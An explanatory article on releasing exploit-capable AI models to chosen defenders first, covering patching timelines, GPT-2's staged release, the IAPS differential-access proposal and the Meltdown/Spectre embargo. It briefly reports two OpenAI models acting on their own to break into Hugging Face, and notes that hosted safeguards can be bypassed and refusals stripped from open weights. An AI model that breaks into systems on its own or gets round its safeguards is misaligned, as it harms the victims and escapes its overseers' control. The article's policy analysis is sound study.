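# Defender-first release of AI cyber capabilities

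## Software flaws, patches and staged release

In a defender-first release, the developer of an AI model that is good at breaking into computers gives it first to chosen defenders, such as software vendors, maintainers of open-source programs, infrastructure operators and government agencies, and only later to everyone else. The practice became prominent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to a group of industry partners and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company wanted defenders to be able to start securing the most important systems before models of similar ability became broadly available.

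The reasoning behind defender-first release is based on how people find, exploit and repair software flaws, and on an earlier experiment in releasing a language model in stages.

### One flaw, two sequences of work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do something, such as take control of a machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

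Suppose a company sells a program that clinics use to receive scanned documents over the internet. The program sets aside 256 bytes of memory for each document's title, then copies in whatever the sender supplied without checking that it fits. A 300-byte title spills into the memory next to that space, which usually crashes the program. But if the sender has chosen the extra bytes carefully, the program runs the sender's instructions instead.

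An attacker first finds the flaw, either by reading the code or by feeding the program malformed files until one crashes it. She then builds an exploit, which means working out what lies next to the title in memory and getting past a modern operating system's protections. Finally, she sends her file to every clinic whose server responds. The exploit doesn't have to work everywhere, because she loses almost nothing if it only causes a crash at some clinics.

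The company's engineers also start by finding the flaw or hearing about it from someone who has. They may write the patch in an afternoon, since it only takes one line to reject titles over 256 bytes. But some older scanners legitimately send long titles, and customers are running three versions of the program, so the engineers have to test the patch with those scanners and versions before they ship it. After it ships, each clinic remains vulnerable until it installs the patch.

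*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical game on these two sequences and assumes they are unequal in length. A defender has to keep the software secure, working and available at the same time, while an attacker only needs a working exploit. The attacker can also keep using that exploit after the patch ships, against users who have not yet installed it.

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists reasons an organisation such as a clinic might delay a patch, most of them respectable. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage or first update other software that works with the program. In regulated fields, the manufacturer may require extensive testing and certification, and a customer who installs the update early can void the warranty. Installing a patch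 can also change security settings by accident or cause problems so serious that staff have to remove it. More testing lowers that risk but gives attackers more time. The guide recommends planning for such disruptions as a normal part of doing business, but it also notes that many organisations cannot keep up with patching.

Some flaws never get a patch because the vendor has gone out of business or stopped supporting the product. These are usually called "forever day" vulnerabilities, according to *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws. The name plays on "zero-day". CERT/CC lists three definitions each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack. They differ over whether the term stops applying when the vendor learns of the flaw, when a fix exists or when the public hears of it. Questions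 about release depend on whether users have anything to install, so the relevant meaning of a zero-day is a vulnerability for which no patch exists yet, usually because its vendor does not know of it. Once the flaw is known but many users remain unpatched, security researchers call it an N-day.

Attackers often exploit a flaw before defenders can fix it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Charrier and Weiner of 138 vulnerabilities that became public in 2023 and were used by attackers. Of these, 97 (about 70%) were zero-days. The sample excludes flaws that defenders closed before anyone attacked them, so it cannot show how likely a typical vulnerability is to be exploited first.

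### What attackers learn from a patch

Releasing the patch gives attackers a second way to find the flaw. Someone who never noticed it in the clinics' program can compare the new version with the old one, which is called patch diffing. The two versions differ by one added check on the length of the title, so she can see which field to overfill. She can then start building an exploit while most clinics still run the old version. AI has also made exploits faster to build. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks.

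A public announcement has a similar effect even where attackers have no patch to study. In the best-known measurement, summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that were attacked before they were public. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, 312 days on average, and their volume then rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The sample is small and the upper figure is an extreme, but the pattern fits the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which a finder tells the vendor privately and publishes only after a patch or an agreed deadline.

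Defenders need enough of a head start to write a patch before attackers find the flaw, and users then need time to install it before attackers reverse-engineer the patch to learn what it fixes.

### Why one model serves both sides

It is hard to build a model that can find and repair software flaws but cannot attack, partly because defenders also have reason to trigger flaws. Maintainers receive many reports of supposed flaws, and the quickest way to show that one is real is to supply an input that triggers it.

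The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, scored teams on both finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Teams entered fully automatic systems that searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them. A system earned one or two points for a "proof of vulnerability", meaning an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and three to six points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). In the final round the organisers tested each patch against the proofs that all the teams had found, so the inputs used to demonstrate flaws were also used to check repairs. DARPA reported signs that finding a vulnerability also helped a system to write the patch. But one finalist, Lacrosse, wrote patches for suspected flaws without first producing such an input.

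A crash is still far short of control of a machine, but it is hard to give defenders the ability to find crashes without the ability to exploit them, because defenders have to rank flaws by urgency. A maintainer with hundreds of reports needs to judge how serious each flaw is, and the most convincing evidence that a flaw is serious is a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. It let an attacker write a few bytes outside the proper area of memory, but they did not class it as critical because they judged that it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Several modest flaws can also be combined. In one test, the model chained four vulnerabilities into a single attack on a web browser.

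A model can become good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities before it can reliably exploit them. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding and fixing them but almost never succeeded in developing an exploit on its own. Mythos Preview often succeeded. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained it specifically for this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching. If they are right, a developer cannot easily build a model that is good at patching but unable to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name exploit development as a main reason for the restricted rollout. They were most worried about the model's ability to assemble pieces into complete attacks.

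This does not mean that attackers must gain more in the end. Carlini and colleagues point to the example of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security people had feared, but defenders now routinely run them on important open-source software. Anthropic expects language models to follow the same path eventually. The case for defender-first release concerns the dangerous period it expects before then, when attackers could come out ahead if developers release models carelessly.

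### Closed models, open weights and safeguards

Whether a developer can control the order of access depends on where the model runs. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

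Developers of hosted models limit misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, monitoring use and banning accounts. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that people can still probe and bypass hosted safeguards, but the provider can repair them, cut a user off or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the refusals, though Commey thinks refusals may still deter casual misuse. A developer can widen access to a closed model in stages and reverse course along the way, but it can't undo publishing the weights because nobody can recall the copies.

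Closed access also has drawbacks for defenders. It can expose their prompts to the provider, and safeguards can block work they need to do. Tech Brew's *A tale of two AIs and an unexpected hack* describes how the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in by two OpenAI models acting on their own in July 2026. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model because the American models it tried had too many guardrails.

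### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI had tried releasing a model in stages seven years earlier, because of a different danger. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a phrase from computer security.

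OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and the larger ones wrote better. It released the smallest (124 million parameters) in February, the second (355 million) in May and the third (774 million) in August. The largest (1.5 billion) followed in November, about nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to study the risks and benefits of each size before deciding on the next. It also wanted to give other researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read. Meanwhile, four institutions, including Cornell University and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, studied the model under special agreements.

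Reactions to the staged release of GPT-2 were mixed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recalled that some people had praised the decision as a smart precaution, while others saw it as a publicity stunt.

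Replication also made the delay shorter in practice than the release dates suggest. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student in Munich planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. That same month, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no previous experience in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of computing time. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could replicate the results, and expected staged release to affect mainly attackers of low and moderate skill.

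When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak support for the delay, since the model may not have been very useful to propagandists. The closest thing to a patch was a program that detected GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone. Software flaws are different because a vendor can remove them during a delay of some months, so that the model can no longer break into the program by the same route.

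A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman and colleagues had already seen in GPT-2's partnerships that each additional partner makes a leak or theft more likely.

The cyber cases raise the same choices, with more at stake: who gets access first, how many can have it before the secret gets out, who decides, how long the head start should last, and what must happen during it. OpenAI picked GPT-2's partners itself, while *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving such choices to a neutral board, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering results. The length of the head start is hard to set because a developer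 may not know how close its rivals are. Commey sets a strict requirement for what must happen in that time. The chosen defenders must have their protection in place before the public release, and also before capable attackers obtain a comparable ability by some other route.

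## The 2025 proposal for differential access

In May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a plan for deciding which defenders should get a dangerous model and on what terms. The plan, *Asymmetry by Design*, calls its strategy differential access, which means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The reasoning behind the strategy is more than twenty years older and began with worries about much larger disasters.

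### Protective technologies first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world where laboratories could soon build tiny self-copying machines, and where a destructive machine was much easier to make than a defence against it. Bans would be hard to rely on, because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial value, and a single breach could destroy the biosphere. But people have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. *Differential technology development* (Wen, 2024) quotes a 2019 version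 in which Bostrom stressed that it also matters who develops a technology and in what context.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to bring the idea to policymakers. Their precedent was climate policy, where the timing of low-emission technologies affects how much damage the dirtier ones do. They also distinguished defensive technologies, which lower the risk from a dangerous technology without modifying that technology, from technologies that offer similar benefits with less risk. A software patch is defensive in this sense because it removes the flaw that an attacker's tools rely on without changing the tools. A model that could find and fix flaws but not exploit them would belong in the other group, though such a model may be hard to build.

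Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, took up the idea and added a political condition. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" replied to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He named his position "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, differential, decentralised and democratic. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin asked for technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. He thought that people who accept central control for safety overlook how often central authorities are the source of the risk. One of his examples was the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

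### What the argument needs

Applied to AI models that find software flaws, the argument has three premises:

- Somebody can give the capability to defenders without giving it equally to attackers.
- Defenders end up safer if they get it first, even though attackers get it later.
- Defenders use the time in between to make repairs that last.

Offensive and defensive technologies are easier to separate in Bostrom's examples than in software. A government can fund vaccines and forbid biological weapons, but attackers and defenders can use the same AI model to find software flaws. Bostrom called advances that help offence and defence equally neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them, in which case they are useful because they increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. Differential access relies on this exception, distinguishing between users because it cannot fully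 separate offensive from defensive technology.

Differential access is hard to reconcile with Buterin's condition that technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge, because a list of approved defenders is only as trustworthy as whoever draws it up. He was writing about technology in general, but his objection applies fairly strongly to restricted cyber models.

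The tools that people build around a model can separate defensive from offensive uses to some extent. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) suggest in *Beyond Glasswing* that developers should train models on data for work that mostly helps defenders, such as writing patches, keeping an inventory of an organisation's machines and sorting security alerts. IAPS also considered giving defenders a narrower model, for instance one without knowledge of biology. Someone who stole that model could not use it to help make a biological weapon, but could still use it to break into computers.

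The claim that order matters is fairly strong for software, because every flaw that maintainers repair early is one fewer for attackers to find when they get the same model. The benefit shrinks if programmers keep adding new flaws, or if the next model finds flaws that this one missed. It also disappears if attackers were never really behind. IAPS notes that they can catch up by using open models just behind the best closed ones, stealing a restricted model or, if they are a state's intelligence services, developing their own. Bostrom had warned that once many people share a technology, stopping its further spread is extremely hard.

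Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that speeding up protection would not be enough if very powerful AI was only a few years away, and that governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work. He found this the most compelling objection to his essay. He proposed starting with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Holding back one model's cyber capabilities is a far milder slowdown and does much less harm to the rest of the economy.

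The premise that defenders will use their time well is the least secure of the three. Buterin thought a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, which implies that a delay has little value in itself. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted head start to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than Western mRNA vaccines, and few of its most vulnerable old people took them. As a result, many people died when the policy ended.

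A chosen defender may also have reasons to leave a flaw open. IAPS mentions EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used from at least 2012 until the flaw became public and was fixed in 2017, but IAPS also names the NSA among the defenders who should get access first. The agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so showing it new flaws early does not guarantee that anyone will repair them. Buterin proposed strengthening the incentive to repair by making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks into it and uses it to do catastrophic harm.

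### Three approaches to access

IAPS proposed three approaches and advised developers to choose a more restrictive one as a model becomes more dangerous.

Promote Access suits models whose cyber abilities are modest or already widely available. The developer releases the model broadly, perhaps with open weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it through discounts, grants or technical help. Differential access is therefore broader than defender-first release, since it includes cases where nobody has to wait.

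Under Manage Access, different users get different versions of the model. In IAPS's illustration, the makers of major operating systems could use the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers could use the model to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get a version with safeguards against both. This lets more defenders take part than a short list of approved users would, but the developer has to check who users are and enforce each tier's limits.

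Deny by Default limits the model to a select few. IAPS reserves this approach for extreme cases, such as a model that gives poorly resourced hackers the abilities of a state, or one that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that coordinated disclosure stops working. At its strictest, only the developer and governments would have access.

Even then, IAPS wanted developers to find some way to help defenders, because refusing everyone access creates what it calls an "offensive overhang". Suppose three countries' intelligence services have models that can break into a common email server, while the company that makes the server is not allowed to use a comparable model. The company cannot find the flaws those services are already exploiting, and the services can collect more flaws the longer the ban lasts. How serious this is depends on how many attackers have such models, and IAPS conceded that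 researchers still knew too little about which AI-enabled threats were the most serious.

### Who counts as a good defender

IAPS would score each candidate organisation on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much damage would follow if the organisation were compromised, either because much of the world's software depends on it or because it provides something essential, such as electricity. Maturity is how well the organisation could use the model and keep it safe. That covers its security, its compliance with regulations and whether it has the staff to adopt new AI tools.

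The two scores produce three types of defender that IAPS thought worth favouring:

- **Keystone defenders** are high on both. Examples are Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the security company CrowdStrike and government cybersecurity agencies.
- **Low-maturity critical actors** matter just as much but have little capacity to use the model. Many operators of power grids, pipelines and water systems are in this position.
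- **Force multipliers** are less critical themselves but skilled enough to improve other people's security. Independent researchers and university laboratories are typical.

IAPS would serve the first two types before the force multipliers. It expected force multipliers to be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

The scoring partly conflicts with that order of priority. One of IAPS's diagrams defines a defender's level as maturity multiplied by criticality. IAPS gives no numerical scale, but if each ran from 1 to 5, a company that makes an operating system would score 25 (5 × 5). A water utility with no security staff would score 5 (1 × 5), the same as a highly skilled researcher whose computer is not critical (5 × 1), although IAPS would put the utility first. IAPS also strongly recommended giving advanced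 capabilities only to organisations that meet baseline standards of security and capacity, which many utilities would not meet. The scores are therefore better for identifying companies that already have good security than for ranking other defenders.

### The six steps, applied to open-source libraries

IAPS set out six steps for developers. Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds memory errors in open-source libraries, such as the code that phones, browsers and hospital scanners use to read image files.

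To assess a model, IAPS recommends a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). If testers give the model a 4 (expert) for finding flaws and a 3 (practitioner) for exploiting them, the higher score should guide the decision. Testers also have to allow for how outsiders might later improve the model's performance. IAPS cites researchers who reached 95% on a set of hacking puzzles by giving models better prompts and standard software tools, when earlier attempts had scored 72% or less.

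The developer sets a specific goal, such as repairing the memory errors in the 100 most widely used image libraries. This narrows the list of candidates and gives the developer something to measure afterwards. A broader goal, such as making open-source software safer, would justify giving the model to almost anyone.

**Choosing the defenders.** Large companies that build these libraries into their products are keystone defenders, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws are force multipliers. The volunteers who maintain the libraries are harder to classify, because their code is critical but they have no compliance department or formal process for handling a break-in. The developer could ask one of the companies to run the model on the volunteers' code and send them finished patches.

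Manage Access is probably the right approach for an expert-level model with vetted users, but Deny by Default would be safer if the model could also turn most of its findings into working exploits within hours.

To plan the release, the developer has to decide how early defenders get the model, how much free use they receive, and who will help them when it doesn't work. IAPS suggested that the industry might agree on a standard head start, such as a 90-day window in which major software developers could use a new tool to search their own systems.

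The developer would build technical controls. Users might have to log in with a physical security key, and classifiers might block requests for exploits from anyone without permission. The developer would also monitor use, but records of this model's work would be valuable to attackers because they would describe unpatched flaws in software on a large share of the world's phones. IAPS recognised that defenders would want to keep such details private, and suggested techniques that let a developer analyse encrypted data without reading it.

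The steps are useful mainly because they require the developer to name a purpose before choosing the users. But the measure of maturity covers whether a defender can adopt the model and leaves out whether the defender can repair everything the model finds, which matters a great deal in this example. A maintainer might learn to run the model in an afternoon and then need two years to work through the results.

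### Four ways to run it

IAPS also sketched four schemes, each intended for a particular problem.

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote Access | Many start-ups and established security vendors | Building products that energy companies can use |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted researchers and academics | Finding flaws, mainly in open-source software, and writing exploits to prove them |
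| Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of keystone defenders | Fixing flaws before software ships and detecting intrusions |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Very few people directly | Attacking a defender's systems as a hostile state would, then reporting the weaknesses |

The rapid response force is the part of the proposal closest to what came later. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the IAPS proposal, pointed out in 2026 that they had named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members, and that all three were partners in Project Glasswing.

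IAPS proposes adversarial testing as a service to address the offensive overhang at the highest levels of capability. A water company, for example, could learn where it was vulnerable without having access to the model, but it would have to let the model's operator into its most sensitive systems. If the operator were an intelligence agency, the company might reasonably worry about what else the agency would do with the results, a concern IAPS also raised.

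### Hospitals and utilities

Low-maturity critical actors are the hardest to help. Energy companies, IAPS's main example, often have control equipment that is decades old and cut off from outside networks. Few of them employ anyone who understands AI, and safety rules slow every change. IAPS concluded that developers should often give the model instead to the companies that supply and protect these operators.

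It is also unclear how much a model that finds software flaws would help utilities. IAPS reviewed five well-known attacks or campaigns against infrastructure. In three of them, including the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States, the attackers got in through mistakes in how the systems were set up, such as remote access that required only a password, and did not exploit any major software vulnerability. The other two involved both setup mistakes and software vulnerabilities, but mostly the mistakes. Five famous cases may not be representative, but they suggest that a utility might gain more from a tool that checks its settings than from the most powerful model available.

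Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that hospitals and utilities often don't need to patch every flaw. These organisations need help deciding which flaws matter and what to do when they cannot install a patch. Cost is another obstacle, since Mythos Preview is roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models.

Ee and Kraprayoon add that many such organisations have been safe largely because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with them. Cheap AI attacks would end that protection. Security vendors have little incentive to build products for a small and fragmented market, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for the work. They cite an American health research programme spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. They also suggest sending engineers to work inside organisations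 that cannot hire their own.

IAPS had warned that restricted access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security vendor Aisle, made the same criticism of the restrictions that followed, in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* The rapid response force partly addresses this criticism, because when Microsoft repairs Windows, even a hospital that doesn't know about the model benefits, but only once it installs the repair.

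### When early access should end

IAPS left several questions for later research, including whether favouring some companies would break competition law and whether attackers would hack the chosen defenders to reach the model. It gave even less guidance on when to end the defender-only period and make the model widely available.

Its advice implies that restricted access could end in two ways. In one, developers gradually admit more defenders as people repair existing flaws and security improves generally. In the other, a comparable open model appears and the developer switches to Promote Access, because holding back the closed model no longer keeps much from attackers. These could happen at very different times. If the open model arrives while half of the image libraries are still unpatched, the developer has to choose between releasing its own model to every defender at once and continuing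 to restrict capabilities that are already public. IAPS did not say how much repair would be enough, or who should decide. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote a year later that a head start needs a viable exit strategy, mainly meaning a way to get defensive tools to the organisations that need them. They did not set a date or a threshold either.

The 90-day window is the closest thing to a fixed limit in the proposal, and IAPS suggested that it could be modeled on coordinated disclosure. A disclosure deadline usually covers one flaw and one vendor, who knows from the first day what to fix. When defenders get access to a new AI model, they may spend much of the 90 days finding the flaws they need to fix.

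## Meltdown, Spectre and other embargoes before AI

The idea of a 90-day window comes from coordinated disclosure, where researchers and vendors have argued for decades about who should learn of a flaw first and how long everyone else should wait. They usually use an embargo, an agreement among the people told early to keep a vulnerability secret until a set date.

### Why the deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

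Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives a vendor 90 days to write a patch and then publishes what it found. Google reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft on 13 October 2014 and released the details on 11 January 2015, exactly 90 days later, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Blasts Google's Handling of Windows 8.1 Flaw Disclosure*. Microsoft planned to ship the patch two days after that, on its monthly patch day, and had asked Google to wait. Google declined, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft blasts Google over Windows 8.1 bug report* (2015). For two days, attackers could read about a flaw that users had no way to patch. But if Google extended the deadline whenever vendors asked, they would soon stop hurrying to meet it.

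*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this dispute. A planner, such as the coordination centre CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release the patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of the damage that attacks do to its customers, so without pressure it usually patches later than would be best for everyone.

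This example uses invented numbers to show how the deadline changes the vendor's choice. Suppose a vendor can finish a patch in 30 days for $600,000, in 60 days for $350,000, or in 120 days for $210,000. Attacks cost $6,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $60,000 a day once it is public but unpatched, and the vendor bears a sixth of these losses.

| Planner's policy | Vendor patches after | Cost of the patch | Cost of attacks | Total |
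|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 30 days | $600,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Publish after 60 days | 60 days | $350,000 | $360,000 | $710,000 |
| Never publish | 120 days | $210,000 | $720,000 | $930,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor waits 120 days because its own share of the damage is only $120,000. A 60-day deadline makes waiting that long much more expensive, because the flaw would be public for 60 days before the patch. Immediate publication gets the fastest patch but does the most harm. The best deadline depends on the numbers, but Arora and colleagues' general point is that it lies between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy. They also found that giving the vendor longer does not always produce a better patch.

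The model assumes that disclosure is worthwhile, which some economists have questioned. Landolt and colleagues cite work by Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models users who may not bother to install an update and a hacker who learns from the update what it fixes. In that model, disclosure is the best policy only if the hacker could find zero-days cheaply. If finding them is expensive, an update may mostly help the hacker attack people who haven't installed it.

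Landolt and colleagues name three conditions for an embargo to protect users. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before someone else finds it, and turning the patch into an exploit must take long enough for users to update. All three conditions were hard to meet in the largest embargo of the 2010s.

### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in how processors save time. A modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. When the guess is wrong, it throws away the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. A malicious program can work out another program's data, including passwords, by measuring how quickly it can read from the cache. Cloud computing was especially exposed because different customers' programs often run on the same machine.

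Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, reported the problem to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). No single vendor could fix it, because Microsoft, Apple and Linux developers had to change their operating systems and Intel had to change its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

Within ten days of learning about the vulnerabilities, Arm told only the customers that design their own chips around its architecture, because it could not check those chips itself. It told customers that use its finished designs in January 2018, because they did not need to write their own fixes, according to Arm's chief marketing officer (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*).

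In a letter to a House of Representatives committee, Intel (2018) described a similar process of informing companies in stages. A core group of companies first developed the fixes. Intel then told some customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, what they needed to know to test and install the fixes, and required them to keep it secret until 9 January. Project Zero's usual deadline would have expired on 30 August, but Project Zero agreed to the later date after consulting the companies. The embargo was planned to last 222 days.

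Many of the people who maintain Linux, which runs much of the cloud, learned of the flaws late. According to eWeek, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that some of them heard rumours on 25 October, and only because another large operating-system vendor had pressed Intel to talk to them. Intel then dealt separately with SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, three companies that distribute Linux, although such companies normally work together on serious flaws. In *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Lutomirski (2018), another kernel developer, thought the usual process would have worked, but "we weren't allowed to have a sane process".

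By then other researchers were getting close. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished a working exploit on 3 December and emailed Intel immediately. Nine days later Intel told them it already knew, as The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) recounted. An intelligence service that made the same discovery would probably have kept it secret.

### Who was left out

FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers, learned of the flaws in late December. OpenBSD, known for its focus on security, and many smaller cloud companies got no advance notice. The largest cloud companies had been preparing for months. When the news broke, several of the smaller ones set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do.

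Projects like OpenBSD may have been excluded partly because they release fixes quickly. Earlier that year, OpenBSD had released its patch for a Wi-Fi flaw called KRACK before the embargo ended, and the researcher who found the flaw decided to notify the project later in future cases. Art Manion, CERT/CC's technical manager for vulnerability analysis, told a Senate hearing that coordinators sometimes don't tell a vendor about a flaw if the vendor's disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). He thought this may have been a factor with Meltdown and Spectre. Excluding vendors that patch quickly can be a sensible way to keep a flaw secret, but it leaves their users exposed.

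The US government also received little advance warning. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* summarised letters from Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of these companies had told CERT/CC or the government's own response team, US-CERT, before the flaws became public. MeriTalk reported Senator John Thune as saying that only IBM had contacted the government in advance. *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (Lynch, 2018) described a later letter in which members of Congress said the only early notice came about a month before disclosure. Intel told the House committee that it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but the flaws leaked first.

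Some Chinese companies knew earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel first told a small group of customers that included Alibaba and Lenovo, and Thune said his committee had confirmed that Huawei also knew before the public did (CyberScoop, *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*). Telling such companies made commercial sense, since Lenovo is one of the world's largest computer makers and Alibaba runs a large cloud. But according to Nextgov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs*, witnesses told the senators that the companies had probably passed the information to Chinese officials and intelligence agencies, and that there was no good way to organise a worldwide fix without China's government hearing of it.

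Nobody has shown that China used the head start. Intel told the House committee it had no indication of attacks before the disclosure. That is only modestly reassuring, because Arm told the Senate it could not detect whether anyone had exploited the flaws.

### How repairs gave the secret away

Linux developers work in public, so anyone could watch them prepare the fix. They were separating the memory of the operating system's core from that of ordinary programs. The change was large and slowed computers down, but they were finishing it unusually fast. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who thought it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure". Just after Christmas, an AMD engineer submitted a small change to exempt AMD's processors from the new protection, and his explanation came close to describing the flaw.

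The technology site The Register published the story on 2 January, according to Digital Trends. A tweet then drew more attention to the flaw, and the companies disclosed it the next day. Google (2018) said it published six days early because of existing reports and growing speculation.

The best-documented clues came from the defenders' own repairs. Stricter confidentiality agreements would not have helped much, because a large change to an open-source program cannot stay hidden while its developers review it. Manion said that public information had begun to appear in November and that, in his experience, a secret that large was unlikely to last through a long embargo.

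### Would a wider circle have been better?

Intel defended telling only a small group about the flaws in advance. It argued that most of the computers controlling power stations and factories were at low risk because they don't usually run unfamiliar programs. It said that telling their operators early would not have produced a fix any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. Intel also said that important protections were already in place by the time the news came out.

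Manion agreed that the process had been "reasonably successful" but thought it had favoured secrecy too much. He recommended following the supply chain, telling the makers of the flawed component first and then the vendors who build on it. In rare and serious cases, coordinators should also warn large service providers and the organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The last group may have no patch to write, but they need to explain the problem to others and keep networks running while people download the fixes.

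The early disclosure showed what could go wrong without that preparation. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting. Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 let any user read protected memory and take complete control of the computer, which was worse than the flaw it fixed. Manion blamed these failures on the complexity of the hardware and, in some cases, on too little time. He advised significant testing before installing the updates on systems that need to be highly reliable, but operators who hadn't known the patches were coming could hardly have done it.

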